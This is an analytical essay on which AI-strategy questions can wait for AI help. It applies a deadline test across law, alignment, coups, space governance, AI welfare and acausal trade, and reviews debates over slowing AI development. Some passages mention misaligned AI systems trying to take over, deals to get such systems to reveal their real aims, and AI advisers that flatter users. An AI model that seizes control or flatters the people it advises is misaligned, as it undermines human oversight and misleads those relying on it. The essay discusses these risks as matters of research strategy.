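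People can also try to make the help more likely, which both Ord and Cotton-Barratt thought could be important. Suppose there is an 80% chance of help that increases the total work on a question a hundredfold. With logarithmic returns, raising that chance by about three percentage points would be worth as much as doubling the present work on the question. Making a tool available to outside researchers could raise the chance for many questions at once, while a paper would usually help with only the question it addresses.

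### Planning without a date

A researcher also has to plan without knowing when transformative AI will come. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the best response is to spread one's expectations over many years instead of siding with those who expect it soon or those who expect it late. Informed experts disagree, and many are very uncertain themselves. When Ord wrote the essay in March 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the likeliest single year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it would arrive more than 25 years later. Ord himself gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive in 3 to 100 years.

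Ord warned against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. He also warned against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since it probably won't until events are already under way.

He gave the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write, publish and circulate it. He thought there was about a 20% chance that transformative AI would arrive within those five years, so a book kept about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guessed that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

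One commenter under *Broad Timelines* expected AI to come much sooner, giving a 50% chance that it would fully automate AI research within five years. Even at those odds, a book that such automation would make useless keeps half its expected value. The commenter still thought most people should focus on early scenarios, because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and because work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late date adapts less well. Vaintrob and her co-authors could use the same argument to favour timely questions.

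Ord thought the world was doing too little to prepare for AI that comes early. He suspected that people already working on AI risks might be doing too little of the work that is useful only if AI comes late. A second commenter doubted that even this group was preparing well for early AI, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment in time.

AI help could arrive at any point in a wide range of dates. If it arrives late, a book has more years to influence people, but a deferred question goes longer without a proper answer, which does most harm if the question has a fixed deadline.

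### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can err by deferring a question when the help never comes, or by working on one that AI later answers anyway. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* expresses concern about both errors and says that people should not let excitement or fear decide which questions they leave to AI.

How sure a researcher has to be depends on what else she could do. Suppose work on a late question would be worth V if no help came, and work on the best timely alternative would be worth T. She should defer the late question if (1 − p)·V is less than T, which means that

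p > 1 − T/V

If the two questions are equally valuable, any real chance of AI help is enough to justify leaving one for later. If the question left for later is worth twice as much as the other, the researcher needs to be more than 50% sure that help will come, and if it is worth ten times as much, more than 90% sure.

A researcher who does the work now as a precaution therefore loses time she cannot get back, perhaps a year, if the work proves unnecessary. If she defers it instead, she can often change her mind while there is still time to do it.

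In hindsight, researchers will look more foolish for doing work that AI help made unnecessary than for waiting for help that never came. Cotton-Barratt noted that people hate being wrong and looking silly, so it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look wasted. A researcher who works on a late question despite a 90% chance of help will look foolish nine times out of ten, even if the question was valuable enough to justify the work. If she defers it and the help doesn't come, she can say that almost everyone expected it to.

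## How can a list of questions be sorted?

Most fields contain some questions that can wait and some that can't, so anyone sorting a list should split its broad entries before judging them. Suppose a field has ten equally important questions. Two will get no AI help in time, and each of the other eight has a 90% chance of getting it. The average chance of help is 72%. Someone who applied that average to the whole field would cut the work on every question to 28% of what it would otherwise deserve, and the two urgent questions would get a fifth of the total. Someone who split the field first would do the same amount of work overall but put about 71% of it into those two.

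*Which questions can't we punt?* uses a diagram to sort questions by the period they concern and by how specific they are. It suggests postponing more of the specific questions as the period gets further away, until only general ones remain. In law, for example, this could mean postponing a question about how courts should treat a contract with a superintelligence, but keeping one about what legal systems do for people today and whether people will still need it.

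### Five steps

Once the entries are narrow enough, the sorter can take each question through five steps.

1. Name the decision that the answer would inform, who will make it and when. A question with no such decision may still be interesting, but it has no deadline.
2. Estimate when AI will become a large help with this kind of question, and when the people who need that help will be able to use it.
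3. Find the part of the work that AI cannot shorten, such as a trial or a negotiation, and apply the deadline test.
4. Work out how anyone would check an AI's answer. If nobody could, a capable AI does not yet count as help.
5. Estimate the probability that usable help will come in time, and reduce the present effort accordingly, as in Ord's formula.

In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, OscarD (2026) suggests giving AI systems the right to leave a conversation. Suppose a company has to decide whether to do this before its next release in six months. Substantial AI help with the ethics is unlikely by then. The incompressible part is short, since changing the product might take a few weeks. The company can measure how many users complain, but it can't check whether the AI is better off. The chance of usable help in time is close to zero, so the company should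 think about the question now. A rough answer will do, because the measure is cheap and the company can withdraw it.

The same steps give a different result when the question is which AI systems can suffer, and how much. Laws covering billions of digital minds may depend on the answer, but probably not until AI is much better at research. Nobody knows how to check an answer, which makes AI less likely to give usable help. Someone who still put the chance of such help at 70% would give the question about 30% of the effort it would otherwise deserve.

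The third step matters most for lists that go beyond strategy. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, while other preparations, such as monitoring for dangerous diseases and defending against them, have built-in delays. An AI could design a monitoring network in an afternoon, but people would still have to install it.

### Verdicts on seven fields

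Vaintrob and her co-authors sorted questions in seven fields. One field is acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each agent does what the other wants because it expects the other to reason the same way.

| Field | Postpone | Consider now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems, including rules that could lead on to later ones |
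| Alignment | Much of the work on aligning or governing superintelligence | Risks from early misaligned systems, and how to make systems safe enough to trust with later problems |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only strong AI makes possible | Defences against nearer-term coups, and coalitions to guard against later ones |
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Some concepts and coalitions, and a limited look at the medium term |
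| Deals with AI systems | Exactly what goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will appear before people want to make them |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to different things AI systems report about themselves | Provisional protections, and which early decisions will be hard to reverse |
| Acausal trade | Most detailed arguments about what it implies | Basic concepts, and cases in which it could matter early |

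They offer these as brief notes that depend partly on background views they do not defend, so the verdicts are informed opinions.

In law, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that legal systems people might design today for superintelligent agents would suit the world those agents end up in. Rules for present systems are easier to justify because the decisions will come soon. For example, they ask who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm, and how anyone could trace its actions to a particular user. Courts may have to deal with such cases long before AI can help them much.

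The verdict on alignment depends on AI progress being gradual. Vaintrob and her co-authors object that much work on superintelligence assumes it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. If lesser systems transform the world first, that work prepares people for a situation they won't face. Soares, who expects AI abilities to leap ahead suddenly, has reason to reject this objection. Vaintrob and her co-authors accept that working directly on superintelligence could be reasonable under some worldviews.

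For coups, they separate designing a defence from building a coalition. Researchers can design a defence against strong AI later, with help from AI, but a coalition takes longer to build, and people are easier to recruit before they know whether they would gain from a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case for early limits on power.

In a deal with an AI, a developer might promise a misaligned system some reward for admitting its real aims instead of trying to take over. Vaintrob and her co-authors do not expect such deals to matter for safety during the early period, though they don't explain why. OscarD is more interested in them. He argues that some powerful systems would try to take over whatever people offered and others never would, but that a system near the boundary might choose differently if people satisfied the preferences that take few resources to satisfy. He therefore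 thinks it is very valuable to research how to find out what an AI stably prefers. This research is timely if systems near that boundary appear before AI can help much with strategy. Answering the timing question in the table could narrow the disagreement considerably.

Most questions about acausal trade fail at the first step. The paper expresses tentative doubt that detailed arguments about acausal trade would change much of what people do in the early period. A correct theory that changed nobody's decisions could wait, even if AI never helped with it.

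### Nanotechnology and space

MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for technology that reshapes human preferences or for nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build objects atom by atom. They expect both to come late in a period of rapid technological progress. They would still like a few people to become experts in them, because these technologies could affect other problems. This is close to Vaintrob and her co-authors' approach of postponing most of the work and making a small investment.

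MacAskill and Moorhouse find more to do now in space governance, because they think decisions about who may mine asteroids could set precedents for much larger claims. Governments will probably make those decisions soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's. Negotiators could agree on the trigger and a basic restriction now, and leave the details until there were resources to divide.

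This is compatible with Vaintrob and her co-authors' advice to postpone the division of galaxies, since mining and galaxies are different sub-questions. The dispute is over how much a rule about asteroids would shape a later rule about galaxies. If it would shape the later rule a lot, the asteroid talks are partly about galaxies too, and some of the thinking about galaxies has a close deadline. If governments would ignore the old rule once the stakes had grown, researchers can judge the asteroid talks by their effect on mining alone.

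### AI welfare

The sharpest disagreement is over AI welfare. OscarD sets out the case for waiting before he disputes it. Finding out whether AI systems have experiences may require breakthroughs in the philosophy of mind. Far fewer digital minds will exist in the next few years than may exist later. Superhuman AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human research on the subject within months or years. If people then reflected carefully and acted on what they learned, research done now would have made little difference.

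He thinks this is probably wrong because the careful reflection may never happen. An AI or a small group of people might take over first and make their own values permanent. Or nobody might take over, and various groups might send probes to other stars while holding whatever views of digital minds they started with. In both cases, what people and AI systems believed beforehand would matter. He thinks these scenarios are likely enough that the prospect of later reflection makes present work only a few times less valuable, rather than tens or hundreds of times.

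He also considers an objection based on the size of the stakes. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people reflect well and 5 if they don't. Making the good outcome one percentage point more likely is then worth 0.95, while making the poor outcome 1% better is worth at most 0.05, or 19 times less. This seems to favour working on the conditions for reflection and leaving AI welfare until later. He replies that settling space without sound policies on AI welfare could be worse than not settling it. If the poor outcome were worth −50, making the good outcome one percentage point more likely would be worth 1.5, while removing 1% of the harm would be worth up to 0.5, or only three times less.

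Another argument for waiting is that some people will copy their minds into computers, and these copies will come to dominate and look after digital minds in general. OscarD finds this somewhat persuasive but notes that the copies might think of themselves as humans and treat other AI systems as competitors.

Although he rejects a general deferral, he would leave most of the hard technical and philosophical work until superintelligence can help. He would put present effort into strategy, modest policies and coalitions, and avoid controversial proposals such as writing AI rights into law. MacAskill and Moorhouse lean toward the opposite priority. They say the most important current work on digital minds is research into which rights would be desirable, and they mention rights to own property and make contracts. They would also consider banning some designs, such as simulations of living people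 who have not consented.

The commenter who disagreed with Vaintrob and her co-authors about AI welfare is closer to their view than the commenter supposed. The commenter thought the best reason to work on it now was to prevent bad norms from becoming fixed, or to establish good ones that impose little burden, but accepted that the questions Vaintrob's group wanted to postpone could wait. Vaintrob's group, in turn, had counted provisional protections and hard-to-reverse decisions among the timely questions. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much effort the timely questions deserve.

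That depends on how long early norms last. *Digital minds takeoff scenarios* warns that a small number of actors may soon make lasting choices about the values of AI systems, including whether digital minds will want to form their own values or be content to serve people. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early technical standards and laws still shape the internet. This is some evidence that early choices can last, though people remember the standards that survived better than those that were replaced. Durability is also a reason for caution because, as OscarD acknowledges, people know so little about AI welfare that they might fix bad norms in place by mistake. Norms that expire or are easy to revise would carry less of this risk, but would also do less to bind a company that later wanted to abandon them.

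### Slow work on foundations

The same commenter also doubted the value of searching for better basic concepts, which the authors rate highly. The commenter called this probably the slowest work to do and the hardest to evaluate, but admitted that this might be a hasty reaction to the word "ontology". Another commenter suggested practical uses for this work, such as encouraging safer ways of building AI and understanding organisations that combine people with AI systems.

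Slow work needs an early start only if AI labour could not shorten it, and work that is hard to evaluate remains so whether a person or an AI does it, so neither property settles whether to do the work now. The best things to work on now are therefore concepts that someone can soon try out on a real decision, such as a definition of a coup that people could use to find gaps in existing safeguards.

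### Who has to make the case?

Vaintrob and her co-authors presume that late-stage questions can wait, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to work on one. They have a plausible reason. Late-stage areas often have the highest stakes and the fewest researchers, so they look attractive by the usual standards. The authors also suspect that grander questions, which are often easier to formalise, draw attention away from awkward questions about the near future.

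A presumption matters only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a quick look leaves 100 late-stage questions in doubt, and ten of them are in fact timely. Deferring all 100 would miss the ten timely questions, while working on all 100 would include 90 projects that could have waited. Deferring them all is better as long as missing a timely question does less than nine times as much harm as doing a project that could have waited. If 25 of the 100 were timely, the threshold would be three times.

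Missing some deadlines could do far more harm than wasting nine projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first settlers of a star system might keep it indefinitely, and someone who agrees should demand less evidence before studying the rules for settlement. But a field with enough people for only 20 of the 100 questions has to choose among them, and Ord's method of weighing each question by its value and its chance of getting help would use more information than a presumption does.

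The presumption also makes deadlines easier to miss, because the specialists most likely to notice them would be working on something else. For example, someone who had set aside space governance entirely might not have known that a United Nations working group was aiming to agree on principles for space resources by 2027. Vaintrob and her co-authors reduce this risk by exempting research on timing, which they consider useful in any late-stage field. The exemption helps only if somebody does that research and repeats it as circumstances change.

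If an AI system might suffer, it seems reasonable to ask those who would wait to show that waiting is harmless. *Digital minds a cautious precautionary approach* objects that this reasoning, which people use for animals, does not carry over directly to digital minds, because giving rights to systems that should not have them is also a serious risk, potentially as great as denying rights to systems that should. Caution about both mistakes favours building the capacity to respond to either. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* similarly prioritises finding out what is robustly good to do now, since it does not expect anyone to resolve the moral status of AI soon.

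It also helps to separate deciding what to research from deciding how to treat AI systems. A field can postpone the question of whether AI systems suffer without treating them as if they don't. For example, a company could let its systems end abusive conversations as a precaution and postpone work on the theory of consciousness.

The burden of proof can also vary with the amount of work involved. A researcher who wants to spend a week finding out whether a question has a deadline should need little justification, while one who wants to spend five years designing a constitution for the galaxy should need a lot.

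### Where careful users would differ

Two people could follow the five steps, agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree because they expect early norms to last for different lengths of time. Suppose they are considering which rights digital minds should have, and both see a 90% chance that AI will help before governments make the main decision. One thinks there is a 5% chance that norms set before then will determine the outcome, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. If present work keeps its full value when the norms last or AI doesn't help in time, has no value otherwise, and the two events are independent, the first person should give present work about 15% of its usual weight and the second 55%. Studying how often early norms have survived once a great deal of money depended on changing them would do more to resolve their disagreement than a better forecast of AI progress.

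They might also disagree about which lives to count most. OscarD addresses his case for waiting to people who give great weight to the distant future, when nearly all digital minds would exist. Someone who cares more about the systems that companies will run next year has an earlier deadline. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* says that rigorous tests of AI welfare look useful now for short-term aims but less clearly useful for long-term ones. It also questions how far present work can reliably influence outcomes that depend on later institutions and technologies.

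Finally, users can split the same field differently. Almost any late-stage question has a sub-question about precedents that sounds urgent, so a researcher who wants to keep her topic can usually find a reason to. She should have to name the people who will set the precedent, the date by which they will do it and what they might do differently with her answer. She could name the working group and the year 2027 for the space resources principles, but neither a group nor a date for the division of galaxies.

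## What should be done now about a deferred question?

Someone who defers a question still has a few jobs to do now, because later researchers could not do them or would do them too late. Most change one of the quantities in the deadline test. If officials get permission to use AI tools before they need them, the help reaches them sooner (A). Good training examples make the help stronger (k), and starting a slow study or negotiation early leaves less incompressible time at the end (L). Slowing AI development might postpone the deadline (D), but it can also delay the help.

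### A rough answer and a date to reopen the question

Vaintrob and her co-authors recommend getting a quick first answer as a hedge, and even a week of work can be very valuable. If each doubling of the hours spent on a question adds the same benefit, as Ord assumed, a researcher who goes from two hours to 40 gets about 43% of the benefit she would get by going from two hours to 2,000, a full year of work. This assumption favors early work, but a week would be worthwhile even if the true figure were half that.

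A first answer to a deferred question can be short. *Which questions can't we punt?* covers seven fields in brief notes, and the note on acausal trade takes only two sentences to identify the exception to watch for, cases in which it could matter early. A commenter added that a topic may catch the public's attention for misleading reasons long before anyone has to decide anything. A sensible first answer could then improve the debate, even if AI later replaced it.

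The first answer should also say when to reopen the question. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look modest, and people may never agree that something serious is happening. A deferred question could have a similar trigger, but somebody has to measure it. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads would be a poor measure of AI's share of the labour, because leading research is different from doing the labour.

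### Records, examples and scores

Some records will exist only if people make them now. A team that defers a study of how opinions about rights for AI systems change should still run the first survey in 2026, because researchers in 2032 can't collect the opinions people held in 2026. Records can also become training data, as the archive of protein structures did for AlphaFold.

Researchers usually throw away their unfinished work, and their published papers rarely list the ideas they tried and dropped. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting working notes and conversations to train AI systems that will do research in the same field. Records of how experienced researchers decide when to drop an idea might be especially useful, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their ideas too early.

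Some people will not want to share such material. Two advocates posting on the Effective Altruism Forum said they had recorded a conversation, given the transcript to a language model and heavily revised the result, but would not share the transcript. People might also speak less freely if they knew an AI would learn from every remark, so a team could record a few chosen projects instead of everything.

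AI developers also need a precise question and a way to score the answers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a good scoring method speeds up progress mainly because an AI can then learn by trying repeatedly without waiting for a person, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. For AI systems that help people avoid big mistakes, they propose a collection of errors that decision-makers have made. The collection should include bad answers that sound convincing, since an AI trained only on obvious failures may learn to avoid only those.

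Relying on a single score is risky. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on one benchmark hardly helped on others. Anyone preparing a question for AI should therefore write several tests and keep at least one hidden.

### People who can judge the answers and people who can use them

The commenter who wanted early work on public debates also compared automating research to hiring, which is easier when you know how to do the job well. If everyone stopped working on a question, there might be nobody left who could tell a good AI answer from a poor one. Preserving that ability need not take much labour. Three people each spending a day a week on the question (0.6 of a full-time post) could try each new AI model on it and keep the graded examples up to date.

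Governments may struggle to find such people. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that official hiring procedures often exclude skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. They suggest reforming these procedures and raising pay for experts in fields such as AI policy and information security.

Outsiders can also judge work inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* reports that the company had begun working with some by the end of November. The evaluators' job is to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how well models are aligned. Their findings could help people judge whether to trust a company's AI on some questions, but would not show whether its answer about space law was sound.

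Decision-makers need practice using AI help before it becomes important. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that governments revise or waive the rules that keep officials in sensitive posts from using leading models, sign confidentiality agreements with the developers, and start training staff now. Permission alone may not be enough, because officials may ignore correct AI advice that they dislike, just as they already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology when they could listen to impartial experts. But a minister who has used an AI adviser on small matters for two years will at least know how often it was right.

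### Making the help arrive sooner and serve more people

Besides collecting data and writing tests, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose building scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task. The next model may make this software obsolete, but building it could still be worthwhile if the extra ability came at a critical time. They also propose making tools easier to use and persuading AI companies and governments to set aside computing power for them. Once AI does most research, whoever allocates computing power will largely decide which questions get answered first.

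They do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. The gain might be only weeks or months for profitable or fashionable applications, but many months or even years for others. Even a few months could matter a great deal. If the AI labour available for a deferred question grew 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI workers in general, getting that labour three months earlier would give researchers about 2.2 times as much on any given date (25^(1/4)).

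Their paper mostly proposes tools, such as AI forecasters, negotiators and treaty inspectors. Since then, technical fields have produced the clearest products, such as Google's tool for reviewing conference papers and the agents Chen and colleagues built for alignment research. Tools for strategy could also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that AI coordination tools could help a small group take power, and that tools for making binding promises could be used just as well for extortion.

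The character of AI advisers matters, as well as when they arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast an adviser that would help a politician pursue narrow self-interest with one that would refuse, and an adviser that flatters its user with one that would question the user's views. They want developers to settle hard cases in advance, such as how confident an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the President must be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it. They assume that users in an open market will prefer honest models. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which weakens that assumption.

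MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many people to have access to advanced AI advice, but not to the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. If only a few company leaders had such advice, others would find it hard to hold them to account. Wide access would also address Ord's worry that researchers outside the AI companies might not get the tools.

### If direct research won't solve the problem

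The essay *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, last revised in March 2026, is more pessimistic about present work. It discusses dangers that would remain even if people solved alignment, such as the mistreatment of AI systems, humans' gradual loss of influence and serious moral error. The author expects almost no progress on these within a decade, because some similar philosophical problems have seen very little progress in 300 years. The essay lists eight topics and warns that getting even one wrong could be catastrophic. If researchers had an independent 90% chance of solving each, they would have only a 43% chance of solving all eight.

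The author considers four alternatives to direct research.

| Alternative | In its favour | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Study which approach to take | Might find work that helps with all the problems at once | Soon loses value, because people have to choose a plan and follow it |
| Pause AI development | AI companies are mostly ignoring these problems | Hard to achieve worldwide, and people who care little about the problems might waste the time |
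| Build human-level AI, use its help, and pause before superintelligence | Keeps the boost to research | The AI must be safe and the pause must come in time |
| Steer superintelligence towards solving the problems itself | Most of the problems come down to mistakes in ethics or philosophy | It might find the right answer without acting on it, and nobody knows how to train it well in philosophy |

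The author doubts that people can achieve a pause or that one would help, but still prefers it because the author doubts the other options more. A version of the third option without any pause comes closest to deferral. People would have to solve everything after AI greatly speeds up research but before it controls the future. The author thinks this could work only if the problems are much easier than they look, because AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy and so will improve itself first.

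This argument is strong against trying to solve all eight problems by hand, but weaker against preparation. A survey, a provisional law or a trained official can be useful without solving anything. By the same reasoning, graded training examples could help AI reach the level of good philosophers but give it little guidance beyond that. Experts can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's, but the author doubts that they can say whether Kant was better than Hume, and thinks these problems need better philosophy than either produced.

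A commenter replied that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the other problems. In another comment under the essay, "alignment" had two possible meanings: an AI that works out ethics and acts on it, or an AI that does what people want. According to the comment, almost everyone works on the second, which would not by itself solve these problems. There is also little sign of large-scale funding for the philosophy. One commenter noted that several companies and governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and other scholars for this work, but none had.

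### Slowing AI to gain time

Whether a delay helps with a deferred question depends on when the delay comes. Suppose AI will be able to help with a question in two years, and AI progress will force a decision on it in three. With that help, the research would take six months, and two years of negotiation would have to follow.

| Delay | Help arrives | Negotiation ends | Decision due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
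| None | Year 2 | Year 4.5 | Year 3 | 18 months late |
| 18-month pause, starting now | Year 3.5 | Year 6 | Year 4.5 | 18 months late |
| 18-month pause, starting when the help arrives | Year 2 | Year 4.5 | Year 4.5 | On time |
| AI progress at half speed throughout | Year 4 | Year 6.5 | Year 6 | 6 months late |

A pause that starts now delays AI help as much as it delays the decision, so simply waiting for that help gains nothing. But if people finished the research by hand during those 18 months, the negotiation would end in year 3.5, a year before the decision.

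Amodei also thought the timing of a delay mattered. In September 2026 he called for slower progress and wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about research that needs powerful models, but it applies less to treaties and institutions, which people could have worked on during the extra years even with weak models.

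NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists Amodei's priorities for the extra time as better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. Amodei also mentioned public deliberation as a use. Researchers who have deferred questions about law or space would benefit only if somebody also spent the time working on those questions.

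In November he called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try waiting 14 days. The company also delayed the start of training its next leading model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

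These steps would gain far less than a year, according to the modelling in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. These are median results, and he stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

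A waiting period could give researchers time to work on deferred questions with AI help. Anthropic's promise covers only research on making future models more capable, so its staff could spend the 14 days using the new model on alignment or strategy. The delay would come when it is most useful, after some of the help had arrived.

Several critics want much more. Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalled comparing the original plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, though the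 driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Others oppose a coordinated slowdown or distrust the people asking for it. President Trump argued that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called the companies' concerns a hoax (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). His former AI adviser David Sacks said that worried companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence (reported in Huang and Isaac, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*). Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public (*Who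 Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Doubts about Amodei's motives bear on who should set the pace, but they do not show that extra time would be useless. Competition does limit how much time a slowdown could gain. If one company slows down and a rival reaches the same abilities three months after the first would have, the delay is at most three months. A delay of a year or two would therefore require most leading developers to take part, probably including those in China.

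MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest gaining time later by speeding up AI software progress now. If developers made more of the possible improvements early, fewer would remain, and an intelligence explosion would begin sooner but proceed more slowly. People would then have longer to use good AI advice before the hardest decisions, but less time for slow preparations before it began. This approach therefore suits questions that depend on AI labour better than those that depend on treaties.

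### Should strategists stop doing strategy?

If so much research on AI strategy can wait, strategists might do more good by preparing AI to take it over. The commenter who made the comparison with hiring raised this with Vaintrob and her co-authors and asked whether Forethought should do strategy at all. The commenter also suggested that doing a lot of strategy might be close to the best way to prepare for automating it, because it produces training data and teaches people what good work looks like, but still expected some conflict between doing strategy and preparing to automate it.

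The two aims are likely to conflict when a strategist chooses questions. If she wants to advise a government, she takes the question that matters most to it, answers it and moves on. If she wants to prepare AI, she would use standard templates and keep documented examples of good work. She would also have reason to follow Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice to automate self-contained tasks that come up often and have clear inputs and outputs. But many important strategic questions come up only once and have no clear inputs.

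Questions that events will soon settle can serve both aims. For example, early in 2027 a strategist could write down what she expects the United Nations working group on space resources to agree on, along with her reasons and the drafts she rejected. If the group keeps to its schedule, she will find out within the year whether she was right. An AI that had not seen the outcome could then attempt the same forecast from the same documents, and she would be well placed to judge its reasoning.

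Strategists also have to keep answering timely questions, and practice on deferred ones becomes less useful with repetition. A few serious attempts at working out how to divide up galaxies might teach a team to recognise a good proposal, but a thirtieth attempt would probably add little.

In 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30% of people working to prevent existential catastrophes should focus on speeding up useful AI applications. They thought the share could reasonably rise above half by the time those applications became very important. Both figures are rough judgements about a field much larger than strategy, but at 30%, most researchers in that larger field would still do other work for now.
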